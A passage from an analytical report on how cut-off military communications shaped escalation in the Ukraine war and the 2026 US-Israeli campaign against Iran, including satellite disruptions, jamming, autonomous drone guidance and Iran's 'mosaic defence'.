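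The games are least realistic about the loss of communications. In the CSIS game, Purple's missiles hit Green's warning radars and satellites, yet the players then received a clear briefing that put their own air and naval losses at 10 percent. In the hacking game, teams with a vulnerability worried about an attack that never came. Payne's simulation is more realistic in one respect, because it occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and only the side responsible knew this was an accident. But each side always knew what the other had done.

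The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to pay for more experimental games about AI and nuclear decisions. A useful game would put players acting as national leaders and field commanders in separate rooms, then cut communication between them or pass along some false reports. Researchers could compare teams with and without pre-delegated authority and see which units kept firing after the leaders wanted to stop. Keating recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while under American depth charges and unable to reach Moscow. None of the games covered here put a player in the captain's position.

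## Jamming and satellite cut-offs in Ukraine

Since 2022, hacking, jamming and decisions about a satellite service have cut off units on both sides of the war in Ukraine from their commanders, which the war games never did to players. These disruptions left leaders and launchers unharmed, so they isolate the effect of losing communications.

### The Viasat hack

Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 with a hack of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did homes and businesses across Europe. Shortly after 5 a.m. in Kyiv, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems inside Ukraine began flooding part of the network with traffic. Just over an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline within about 45 minutes. The attackers had broken into the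 network's management system and sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. Most of the modems active in Ukraine stopped working.

The attack did not damage the satellite, and a factory reset could revive a modem. The network was stable again within days, but undoing the attack took weeks because many customers needed a new modem. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 of them by the end of March.

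Most of the affected customers were outside Ukraine. iiab.live's *Viasat hack* cites a Reuters report that the outage hit thousands of wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating electricity, but their operators could no longer monitor them remotely. Russia had disrupted infrastructure in a NATO country on the first day of the war. CFR's *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the hack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Western governments did not formally blame Russia until May. By then the war had killed thousands of people, so the hack, which had killed nobody, was a minor grievance.

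The military effect of the KA-SAT attack is disputed. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a "huge loss in communications", according to a Reuters report cited in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Later that year he said the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept satellite links as a backup. The later account is more convincing, because Ukrainian forces went on to mount a coordinated defence of Kyiv.

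### Starlink and DELTA

Ukraine had few space systems of its own, so it turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The first terminals arrived within days of the invasion. Starlink became critical to Ukraine after Russian strikes badly damaged the country's ground networks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Insider, a Russian news site in exile, calls it the main tool for communication and combat command across Ukraine's armed forces.

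These links carry the data for DELTA, Ukraine's closest equivalent to the Maven system. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes how DELTA began as a digital map and now serves the whole military from the cloud. One of its AI tools, Avengers, searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. Another, Vezha, processes drone footage so analysts can identify what it shows.

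When a unit loses its satellite terminal, it stops receiving new detections and headquarters stops receiving its video. DELTA itself is undamaged, because its data and AI tools are elsewhere. Voice and short messages can still go by radio, but live video needs far more capacity, so the AI tools lose their input while commanders can still give orders.

Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. SpaceX blamed its own software. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said crews flew missions without live broadcasts and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Commanders kept operating with less information about the battlefield, but the outage was too short to show how they would manage without Starlink for a week.

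### Blocking Russia's terminals

Russian troops were using smuggled Starlink terminals for fixed communications by the end of 2023, according to Khimich (2026) in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*. They needed Starlink because Russia's military systems could not offer the same service, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 Russia also began using Starlink to guide drones on a large scale. One drone circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026 without being stopped.

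The drones mainly threatened Ukraine's logistics. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Rubikon, a special Russian unit, used them against moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, the main Ukrainian supply route in the western Donbas. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judges that months of strikes on supply routes probably helped Russian troops advance towards Pokrovsk and Huliaipole.

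Ukraine responded with a whitelist. From 2 February 2026, a terminal in Ukraine could work only if its owner had registered it with the Ukrainian government. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that most Ukrainian users had registered in time and had no serious problems. Russian units had to rely mainly on older means of communication for several days. By 9 February they were receiving large deliveries of terminals for Russian satellites and guiding more drones through mesh networks, in which many small radios relay each other's signals.

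The Moscow Times (2026) reported that infantry and drone teams near the front suffered most, since headquarters further back could use cables or fixed satellite dishes. Russian infantry assaults fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff*. The Atlantic Council cites reports that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in five days, about as much as Russia had gained in all of December. In one incident, Russian troops reportedly killed twelve of their own soldiers after a terminal failed.

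Starlink was probably not the only cause of the collapse in communications. CEPA's *Sound of Silence* partly blames the Kremlin's restrictions on Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used. But Carnegie Endowment reports that the authorities agreed to delay slowing Telegram in the war zone, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. Some of the land that Ukraine "retook" may never have been under firm Russian control, according to OSW's *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war* (2026). RNZ (2026) reported that Russia had still gained territory overall in the first half of February.

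Russia's long-range bombardment barely changed. OSW published these Ukrainian figures for two consecutive weeks:

| Period | All drones | Strike drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 February | 1,399 | 870 | 63 |
| 10 to 17 February | 1,155 | 740 | 68 |

The number of drones fell by 17 percent and the number of missiles rose by 8 percent. One large raid more or less could explain the change, since a single raid on 7 February involved 408 drones. Missiles and most long-range drones fly to fixed targets that planners choose in advance and do not need a live link. The cut-off therefore slowed attacks that depend on fresh information and constant coordination, but Russia could still bomb power stations. Russia did not noticeably increase the bombardment to compensate.

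Russian forces also looked for ways around the block. In February they offered Ukrainians money to register terminals for them, according to Ukraine's security service. One Russian agent registered more than 1,000, Khimich reports. Russia also set up relay stations in Belarus to control drones over Ukraine, according to CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications*. This expanded Russia's use of a third country's territory, a mild form of horizontal escalation. But Belarus was not a new participant, since it had already let Russian troops invade from its soil in 2022.

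### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

In October 2026 Ukraine lost part of its own satellite service. Many of its drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which Ukraine gets through a contract with the US government. On 14 October the drones' terminals began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. A Ukrainian corps near Huliaipole cancelled some missions that day, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). Meduza reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and then rose again. Stationary terminals kept working, so the limit did not shut down Ukraine's command posts.

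Two American officials and one Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. President Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request. Musk said that any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president.

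On 24 October, ABC News reported that Ukraine's defence minister had said full Starlink service was restored (*Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, 2026). The speed limit was back by 12 November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, including interceptors that have to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Two Ukrainian military sources told Myronyshena that strike missions in Russian-occupied territory were suffering heavy drone losses and that commanders had cancelled some of them (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). At the start of December, SpaceX was still attributing the trouble to a technical issue (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's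 Starshield?*, 2026).

If the White House did impose the limit to stop the refinery attacks, it chose an indirect method. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, notes that Starlink does not operate in Russia, so drones attacking refineries deep inside the country cannot depend on it there. The limit mainly affected attacks on Russian forces in occupied Ukraine and the defence of Ukrainian cities. Vivdych (2026) reports in *US wants Ukraine's strikes closer to the front* that Washington was meanwhile urging Ukraine to strike closer to the front, but the limit made those strikes harder. The limit could work as political pressure, but it did not take away Ukraine's means of escalation.

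### A company that can switch off an army

SpaceX had faced a similar decision in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with sea drones. Musk refused to provide Starlink coverage for the attack and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. His fear of Russian retaliation may have been exaggerated, since Ukraine later attacked the fleet many times without a nuclear response. But he had to decide before anyone knew that, and he had no public mandate to make such a decision.

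Starlink is hard to destroy by force because it has thousands of satellites, and losing a few matters little. In Schneider's terms, though, its many small nodes have one hub at the top, and the person in charge of that hub can disconnect an army without damaging any satellites. CSIS's *Bridging the Gap* warns that an individual in this position can act as a "single shutoff point".

The US government shares this power over Starshield. *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the contract ends in 2027 and that Kyiv wants urgent talks on a new one. Public control should make decisions more accountable than leaving them to one businessman, but in October the White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX did not give Ukraine a clear public answer about who was responsible. A commander who loses a link may have to consider whether the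 cause was an enemy attack, a fault, or a decision by a company or an ally.

SpaceX's role in the war also exposes it to retaliation. The company blocked Russian terminals at Ukraine's request, which makes it hard to see the company as neutral. A Russian diplomat had already warned at the United Nations in October 2022 that commercial satellites could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Russia has tried to jam Starlink but has not physically attacked its satellites.

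### Jamming and onboard guidance

Jamming has continued every day since the invasion. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. They put Ukraine's drone losses at about 10,000 a month. Jamming also made satellite-guided weapons less accurate. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted.

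Jamming is most effective near the target because a radio signal's strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power. A drone halfway between them receives both signals equally strongly, but when it is 10 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 20² = 400 times stronger. Radios have ways to resist jamming, so the jammer's real advantage is smaller, but the operator is still most likely to lose contact with the drone in the last seconds of the attack.

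One solution to jamming is to let the drone complete its attack by itself. The operator marks a target on the video, and software on the drone then tracks the target's shape and steers towards it. Another is to connect the drone to its operator by a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect and which lets the operator keep more control.

| Guidance | Who chooses the target | What jamming near the target does |
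|---|---|---|
| Radio | The operator | The drone usually misses |
| Fibre-optic cable | The operator | Nothing; the operator can still call off the attack |
| Radio, then onboard tracking | The operator | The drone continues, and the operator cannot call it off |
| Onboard search | Software, within an area that people choose | The drone continues, and no person may have seen the target |

With onboard tracking, the loss of human control is brief. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A civilian could walk into view in that time, but a person has still decided what to attack. A drone that searches for its own target may fly for many minutes without anyone confirming what it has found. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets without human confirmation.

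Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that onboard guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit needs between one and two drones per hit on average, down from nearly seven. This gives commanders a strong reason to use the software even if they would prefer to keep control until the end of the flight.

Onboard guidance has spread more slowly than this advantage would suggest. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones among Ukraine's purchases in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones the country made that year. In 2025 the American company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, although other companies also sold kits. Both sides widely adopted fibre-optic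 drones in the same period. Neither side publishes a count of its AI-guided drones, so their share in late 2026 is uncertain. After the Starlink block in February, analysts told RFE/RL that Russia still had drones with autonomous guidance and radio-controlled drones, but that these were slower and less accurate.

So far, onboard guidance seems to have affected drone tactics more than the spread of the war. It makes jamming less useful and lets a unit destroy a vehicle with fewer drones. There is no well-documented case in which a drone's own choice of target led either government to widen the war. The greater concern is that, during a ceasefire or crisis, leaders may be unable to stop an attack already under way. A radio-controlled drone usually fails harmlessly when it loses its signal, but one that searches for targets may carry on. Jamming is easily reversible, but the autonomy it encourages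 is likely to outlast the war. Satellite speed limits give Ukraine another reason to develop that autonomy.

### Why the war did not widen

Jamming affected countries outside the war. The airline Finnair suspended flights to the Estonian city of Tartu for a month in 2024 because of interference with satellite navigation. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. This was the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, while Polish leaders considered the incursion deliberate. If Belarus was right about even some of the drones, jamming contributed to the clash. NATO held consultations and sent more aircraft to its eastern border, but it did not enter the war.

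Reversibility explains less of this restraint than one might expect. The Viasat hack took weeks to repair, and Russian forces have been blocked from Starlink since February 2026, yet neither widened the war. Redundancy fits the Russian case better, because units switched to radios, cables and other satellites within days. They fought less well, but their leaders could still follow the war and communicate with most of the army.

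The expectation of disruption also helped limit escalation. Radios fail every day on the front, so a commander can infer little from a lost signal about what the enemy plans next. These attacks also did not touch Russia's nuclear forces, unlike Ukraine's strikes on early-warning radars. A sudden loss of communications would be much more alarming at the start of a war between the United States and China.

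Neither Western governments nor Russia chose to widen the war over these disruptions. Western governments condemned the Viasat hack, and Russia did not attack SpaceX's satellites after the company blocked Russia's use of its terminals. But both had strong reasons, mostly unrelated to communications, to avoid a war between Russia and NATO. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that attacking a command network is safe when the countries involved are closer to fighting each other.

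The war in Ukraine is also a limited test of the first-strike incentive. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so neither had to choose between attacking first and keeping the peace. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities. Losing a network could still have led Russia to attack new kinds of target or other countries, but there is little sign that it did.

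## The attack on Iran's command network in 2026

In Iran, the United States and Israel attacked the command network, the leaders and the launchers together, whereas the disruptions in Ukraine had left leaders and launchers unharmed. Their campaign began on 28 February 2026 with hacking and interference against Iranian communications, and with air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the high command. Iran's fire at Israel fell sharply within a day. But Iran also attacked countries across the Gulf that had not joined the war, so disabling the network did not stop the war from spreading.

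### The opening hours

Intelligence officials had learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his compound in Tehran on a Saturday morning, and the attackers timed the start of the war to that meeting. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of what followed. Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, and one showed where the officials' drivers and bodyguards liked to park. The cameras and data from hacked mobile phone networks confirmed that the meeting was going ahead. A cyber operation then disrupted mobile phones near the compound so that Khamenei's guards could not receive a warning.

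That operation affected one neighbourhood, but General Caine claimed that the American effort did far more. He told reporters on 2 March that Space Command and Cyber Command were the "first movers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*. Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* quotes him as saying that they left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". The Pentagon has not identified the systems it used, but Charles Galbreath, a space analyst at the Mitchell Institute, suspects that space forces tried to block Iran's satellite communications.

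American forces bombed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They focused on air defences, command sites and supply networks, while Israel focused on missile launchers and leaders, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Besides Khamenei, the strikes killed the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls Iran's long-range missiles. They also killed the general staff's head of planning and operations and two of its senior logistics officers, who would have helped organise a long campaign.

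Iran caused some of the disruption itself.

| Disruption | Who caused it | What is known of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with military communications and sensors | US Cyber Command and Space Command | Caine called it effective; the details are secret |
| Loss of mobile phones near Khamenei's compound | The attackers | His guards could not receive warnings |
| Messages on news sites and a prayer app | Probably American and Israeli hackers | They urged the security forces to disarm |
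| Nationwide internet blackout | Iran's government, about four hours into the attack | Connectivity fell to about 1 percent |
| Officers staying away from their bases | The officers, for fear of air strikes | Unnamed sources told opposition media that orders were hard to pass on |

Iran's government routinely shuts down the internet during unrest, and ISW thinks it did so this time to prevent protests. The blackout may also have cut off some of the attackers' access to Iranian phones and cameras. Uren argues that this limits what cyber operations can do in a war, because the more damage they do, the more likely the victim is to shut down its internet. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that their camera and phone data also became less useful once the bombing began, because people stopped following the routines the cameras had recorded.

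The blackout makes Caine's claim hard to check, because American hackers, a bomb or Iran's own government could each have cut off a unit's communications on 1 March.

### What AI contributed

The best public evidence of AI in the campaign is the Pentagon official's statement that the Maven system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The statement does not show how many of those targets Maven found, or how many of them human analysts would have found without it. Uren writes that the attackers in the operation against Khamenei relied on intercepted signals, hacking and human sources that Israel had built up over years, and does not mention AI.

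AI probably did more to keep Iran's forces under attack than to break their command network at the start. The bombing's first-day total of more than 1,000 targets was about three times its daily average over the whole 38 days. Planners could have chosen most of those first targets long before the war, because command posts, air defence sites and missile bases do not move much. Sorting images quickly matters more afterwards, when analysts have to find launchers that have moved and check what the first strikes destroyed.

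### Mosaic defence

Iran had spent about twenty years preparing for the loss of its leaders. After the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, IRGC officers concluded that American forces could quickly defeat a state that depended on a few people in the capital. The Soufan Center (2026) traces their plan to a study of American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans. Chinese officers had studied some of the same campaigns and learned to attack an enemy's network, while the Iranians learned to fight without their own.

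General Mohammad Ali Jafari introduced the plan, called mosaic defence, in 2005. In September 2008, as commander of the IRGC, he divided the force into 31 provincial corps. Each could conduct operations in its own area without central approval, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026). The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank, adds that about ten regional headquarters reportedly oversee the corps and that each corps has its own intelligence organisation.

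Before the war, Khamenei added a succession plan. Annahar's *Iran's supreme leader's inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios* cites a New York Times report that he set up four levels of successors for the military and government officials he personally appointed. Commanders also had to name up to four replacements in case an enemy killed Khamenei or cut off his communications. Units also received general instructions in advance, a form of pre-delegation.

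A named deputy can replace a dead commander, but cannot receive new orders if the communication link is broken. Units can still follow instructions given in advance, but nobody can change those instructions until the link is repaired. A force with such instructions will therefore follow a plan written before the war for as long as an attacker keeps it isolated.

Jafari designed the system mainly to resist a ground invasion. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted by RFE/RL, says it was meant to help provincial units and the Basij, a volunteer militia, fight an invading army. In that kind of war, the damage from a local commander's bad decision mostly stays inside Iran. But in 2026 Iranian units had drones that could fly 2,000 kilometres, so a bad decision could bring another country into the war. It is unclear how much of the provincial system applied to the crews who fired the long-range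 weapons.

Mosaic defence had also failed its first test, the 12-Day War of June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and killed senior commanders within the first 48 hours. Iran was slow to retaliate. It went on to fire between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones in twelve waves, but the waves became smaller and less coordinated. Early assessments attributed this to the destruction of launchers, radars and supply sites. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) suggests that the deaths of commanders at several levels also mattered, because they left posts empty, with nobody to coordinate the fire.

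In 2026 Iran hit several Gulf states within hours of losing its supreme leader. Carvalho and Rego attribute the improvement over the previous June partly to lessons learned then and partly to warning. The United States had spent weeks assembling its largest force in the region since 2003, which gave Iran time to plan. Comparing the two responses provides the best evidence that preparation can defeat the immediate purpose of a decapitation strike, because Iran faced one of the same attackers both times. But the comparison is imperfect, because much of Iran's early fire in 2026 went to the Gulf, which is closer than Israel and easier to reach.

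Iran did not use the warning to attack first. Its leaders expected an attack on themselves and their communications and had seen the effects of one eight months earlier, so they should have had a strong incentive to strike first. Mosaic defence may have weakened that incentive by making it safer to wait, as a good fallback does in the capability/vulnerability calculation. But Iran was also much weaker than its enemies and was still negotiating with Washington, which would have been good reasons not to start a war even without a fallback.

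### Fewer barrages at Israel

ISW counted at least 20 missile barrages at Israel on 28 February and four in the 24 hours that ended at 4 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, a fall of 80 percent. The count comes from the warnings that the Israeli military sent to civilians, and it measures barrages, not missiles. Fewer barrages could contain just as many missiles, but ISW describes the later waves as small, so the number of missiles probably fell as well.

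A broken network that limited Iran's ability to fire would produce such a fall. Iran's stated intentions also fit this explanation. Once Khamenei's death was public, the IRGC promised the "most devastating operation" in the Islamic Republic's history against Israel and American bases, but its fire at Israel then decreased. This suggests that the IRGC could not do what it wanted, although armies make such threats for effect.

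Air strikes had also hit Iran's missile launchers. In explaining Iran's limited response, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) first cites the strikes on launchers and missile stores, and adds only that strikes on the command network "may also be limiting Iran's response". Satellite images showed damage at several missile bases, including those near Esfahan and Yazd. Israel also attacked the entrances to underground stores, which can trap undamaged launchers inside. By 24 March the Israeli military said it had carried out more than 600 strikes on ballistic missile sites, according to a later ISW update (2026). Israeli intelligence reported absenteeism, burnout and low morale among the missile crews. Israel has an interest in describing its enemy this way, but crews who expect an air strike whenever they bring out a launcher have an obvious reason to stay away.

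Poor timing is better evidence of damage to the network than smaller salvos are, because losing launchers makes a salvo smaller but does not disrupt its timing. Drones and missiles have to arrive together to overwhelm air defences, and ISW found that Iran's did not, though it based this partly on a single drone that Israel intercepted on the first day. Drones take hours to reach Israel and missiles take minutes, so coordinating them is difficult even with working communications, and Iran had struggled with it in June.

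Whether Iran's fire recovered along with its communications could show whether losing the network had weakened it. Iran did regain the ability to respond quickly. Noonan (2026) reported in *Iran Update, September 1, 2026* that Iran struck American and allied bases on 1 September, the same day as American strikes on Iranian military targets. But by then Iran had had months of ceasefire in which to repair launchers and train crews as well as restore its links. The loss of the network probably made the first week's fire at Israel weaker and less coordinated, but nobody can say by how much.

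### Strikes across the Gulf

While Iran was firing less at Israel, it was firing on a large scale at the Gulf states. By 1 March the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had together reported intercepting 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones. The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reported that Iran had fired more than 500 missiles and 2,000 drones at the Gulf states by 9 March.

| Weapon | Intercepted by three states in the first two days | Fired at all Gulf states by 9 March |
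|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 307 | More than 500 |
| Drones | 969 | More than 2,000 |

At least 150 missiles a day reached the three countries' defences in the first two days. The other 200 or so were spread over about a week, or fewer than 30 a day. The early figures leave out Qatar, Saudi Arabia and every missile that got through, so the real decline was probably steeper unless the later total was well above 500. Fire at the Gulf therefore declined as well, but only after a very large opening attack. Crews may have hurried to use their launchers before American and Israeli aircraft found them, or they may equally have been following a plan to fire most of the missiles at the start.

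Iran's attacks hit all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Most of them host American forces, whose bases Iran also damaged, but their governments had urged the United States not to go to war. The attack on Oman was surprising because Oman had mediated the nuclear talks. On 1 March, Iranian drones attacked the Omani port of Duqm. One drone hit housing for foreign workers and injured one person, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks, according to The Jerusalem Post.

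The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that day, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reports that he called military units "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were following general instructions received in advance. This is the clearest statement by any official in the war that a military had lost control of its units. bne IntelliNews' *Iran to halt attacks on GCC countries* cites sources in Muscat who say the IRGC called the strike a mistake and apologised.

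Araghchi had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Iran needed Oman as a mediator, and blaming isolated units allows a minister to apologise without admitting that his government chose the target. At about the same time, he boasted that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end", as The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026) reports. A government would struggle to do that if it could not choose its own targets.

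Others think the whole Gulf campaign was deliberate. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) notes that Iran hit the Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which suggests it planned the operation in advance. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, finds a purpose in each kind of target. It says attacks on bases endangered American troops, while attacks on ports and airports showed Gulf governments the danger of hosting those troops. Iran also struck the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia and the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar. European gas futures rose 76 percent in a week and oil passed $110 a barrel, so even countries far from the war faced higher energy costs.

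It is very unlikely that isolated crews improvised these attacks. To send hundreds of missiles and drones at several countries in two days, somebody must have prepared the target lists and moved the weapons into place beforehand. But Khamenei and his generals could have approved the targets before the war, and isolated units could have carried out the plan after the generals were dead. On that reading, the spread of the war to the Gulf was deliberate horizontal escalation. The damage to the network affected what came afterwards, because nobody could reliably adapt the plan to events.

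The attack on Duqm, in Oman, fits this reading well. The US Navy has had an agreement to use the port since 2019, so a crew with general instructions to hit ports that serve American forces could have chosen it as a target. Someone in Tehran who could reach the crew might have ruled it out to protect the talks. The attack was probably an escalation that the surviving leaders did not want, though it was not accidental use, since the crew meant to launch the drones. It injured one person at one port and was still a small part of the campaign.

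Iran would have had strong reasons to widen the war even with perfect communications. The United States had declared that it wanted to topple the regime, and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that killing Khamenei had crossed a red line. Iran's enemies had killed its head of state and were calling on its soldiers to lay down their arms, so its leaders could conclude that the attack was unlimited without misreading it. The war is therefore weak evidence of how a government would react to losing its network if its survival were not at stake.

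Iran also had little AI-supported command to lose. Its preparations consisted of deputies, provincial staffs and standing orders, which work without a data centre. A military built around a system like Maven would find it harder to pick new targets if an enemy cut its links. But its crews could still attack refineries, ports and airports from a list of coordinates, because these sites don't move, just as Russia kept bombing power stations without Starlink. Cutting off a crew may even push it towards fixed civilian sites, because it can no longer find moving ships or aircraft. Its attacks would then have less military value but be more likely to widen the war.

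### An order to stop

On 7 March Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to neighbouring countries for Iran's strikes on them. He was on the three-member council that had taken over Khamenei's duties, and he said it had told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbours "unless we are attacked by those countries", according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). According to Tag (2026), he said the forces had been operating with a kind of "fire at will" authority after losing their commanders.

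The attacks continued that same day, and air defences intercepted missiles or drones in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the Emirates and Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Strikes continue despite Iranian president’s apology* (2026). The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) reports that Pezeshkian withdrew his conciliatory remarks on 8 March after hardliners criticised them.

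After the president's speech, the armed forces' spokesman, General Abolfazl Shekarchi, defended the strikes, declaring that Iran had "not hit countries that did not provide space for America". If an order to stop had failed to reach the units, one would expect headquarters to repeat it instead. His statement therefore weakens the case for seeing this as what pessimists predict, that leaders who want to stop cannot reach their units. Modern Diplomacy makes roughly the pessimists' argument, attributing the gap between the president's words and the army's conduct to a command structure built to run without central direction.

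The problem was at least partly a lack of authority. The IRGC had answered only to Khamenei and now seemed to be choosing its own targets (Fortune, 2026). Iran's president does not command the armed forces, and *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (Harisi, 2026) found it unclear who could enforce the halt. Restoring communications would not have made the IRGC obey Pezeshkian. Khamenei was the one person whose order to hold fire it would have followed, so killing him may have done more to prevent restraint than the cyber operations did.

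Some units may also have missed the order. No public record shows who received it and when, so the two failures can't be told apart. Either way, surviving leaders announced a limit on the war one week after the decapitation, and it was broken within a day. Anyone who plans to disable an enemy's command and then negotiate has to consider who will be left to carry out an agreement.

### From the April ceasefire to the blockade

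Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire between Iran and the United States, which began on 8 April. The United States extended it indefinitely on 21 April, and it lasted with interruptions for three months. When it began, Iranian leaders could evidently get most of their units to hold fire, so pre-delegation had not made the force impossible to stop. But they had had five weeks to restore contact and settle who was in charge. Isolated units were most dangerous in the first days, when an attacker hoping for a short war would most want the other side to be able to stop fighting.

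Killing Iran's leaders did not bring down the regime. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and by July security officials and experts described the new leadership as more entrenched and more hardline than the old one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The new leaders might have hardened in any war that killed their colleagues, but the outcome is evidence against the idea that removing leaders makes a state easier to coerce. Middle East Eye judged Iran "harder to paralyse than many assumed", though unable to stop the air campaign over its territory.

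The conflict shifted from fighting to pressure on trade. After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran on 13 April. In June, President Trump signed an agreement that lifted the blockade and set a 60-day deadline for a final settlement. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July over Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the channel through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf. Trump declared the ceasefire over but said that talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). The blockade resumed on 14 July. The 60-day deadline, described in WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), passed in August without a settlement.

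The later rounds of escalation look like decisions made at the top. Saunders (2026), in *Iran Update, September 4, 2026*, interpreted that month's Iranian attacks on American assets as a sign that decision-makers were dissatisfied with the state of the war. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, stayed out of the fighting in its first days, when a source in Sanaa told The National that they would intervene "at the appropriate time". They began an offensive in September and attacked Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones in October. Because the war spread seven months after the February air strikes, through an ally that chose when to join, the damage to Iran's communications does not explain its spread.

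By late November, Iranian officials were openly calling the situation unsustainable and discussing the use of force to "break the blockade", according to Critical Threats Project's *Iran Update, November 30, 2026*. Mohsen Rezaei, the general who runs the Supreme National Security Council, gave it a new policy staff (Moorman, Doran and colleagues, *Iran Update, December 1, 2026*), mostly to deal with the economy and domestic stability. Nine months after its enemies tried to destroy its central institutions, Iran's government is thus building them up again.

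The war had not ended by 4 December. *Live Updates* (Andrews and Shawkat, 2026) reported that Iran's top security official said that day the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable. American forces had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships and had just destroyed their second Iranian mine-laying drone in a week. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

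## Iranian strikes on American radars, communications and headquarters

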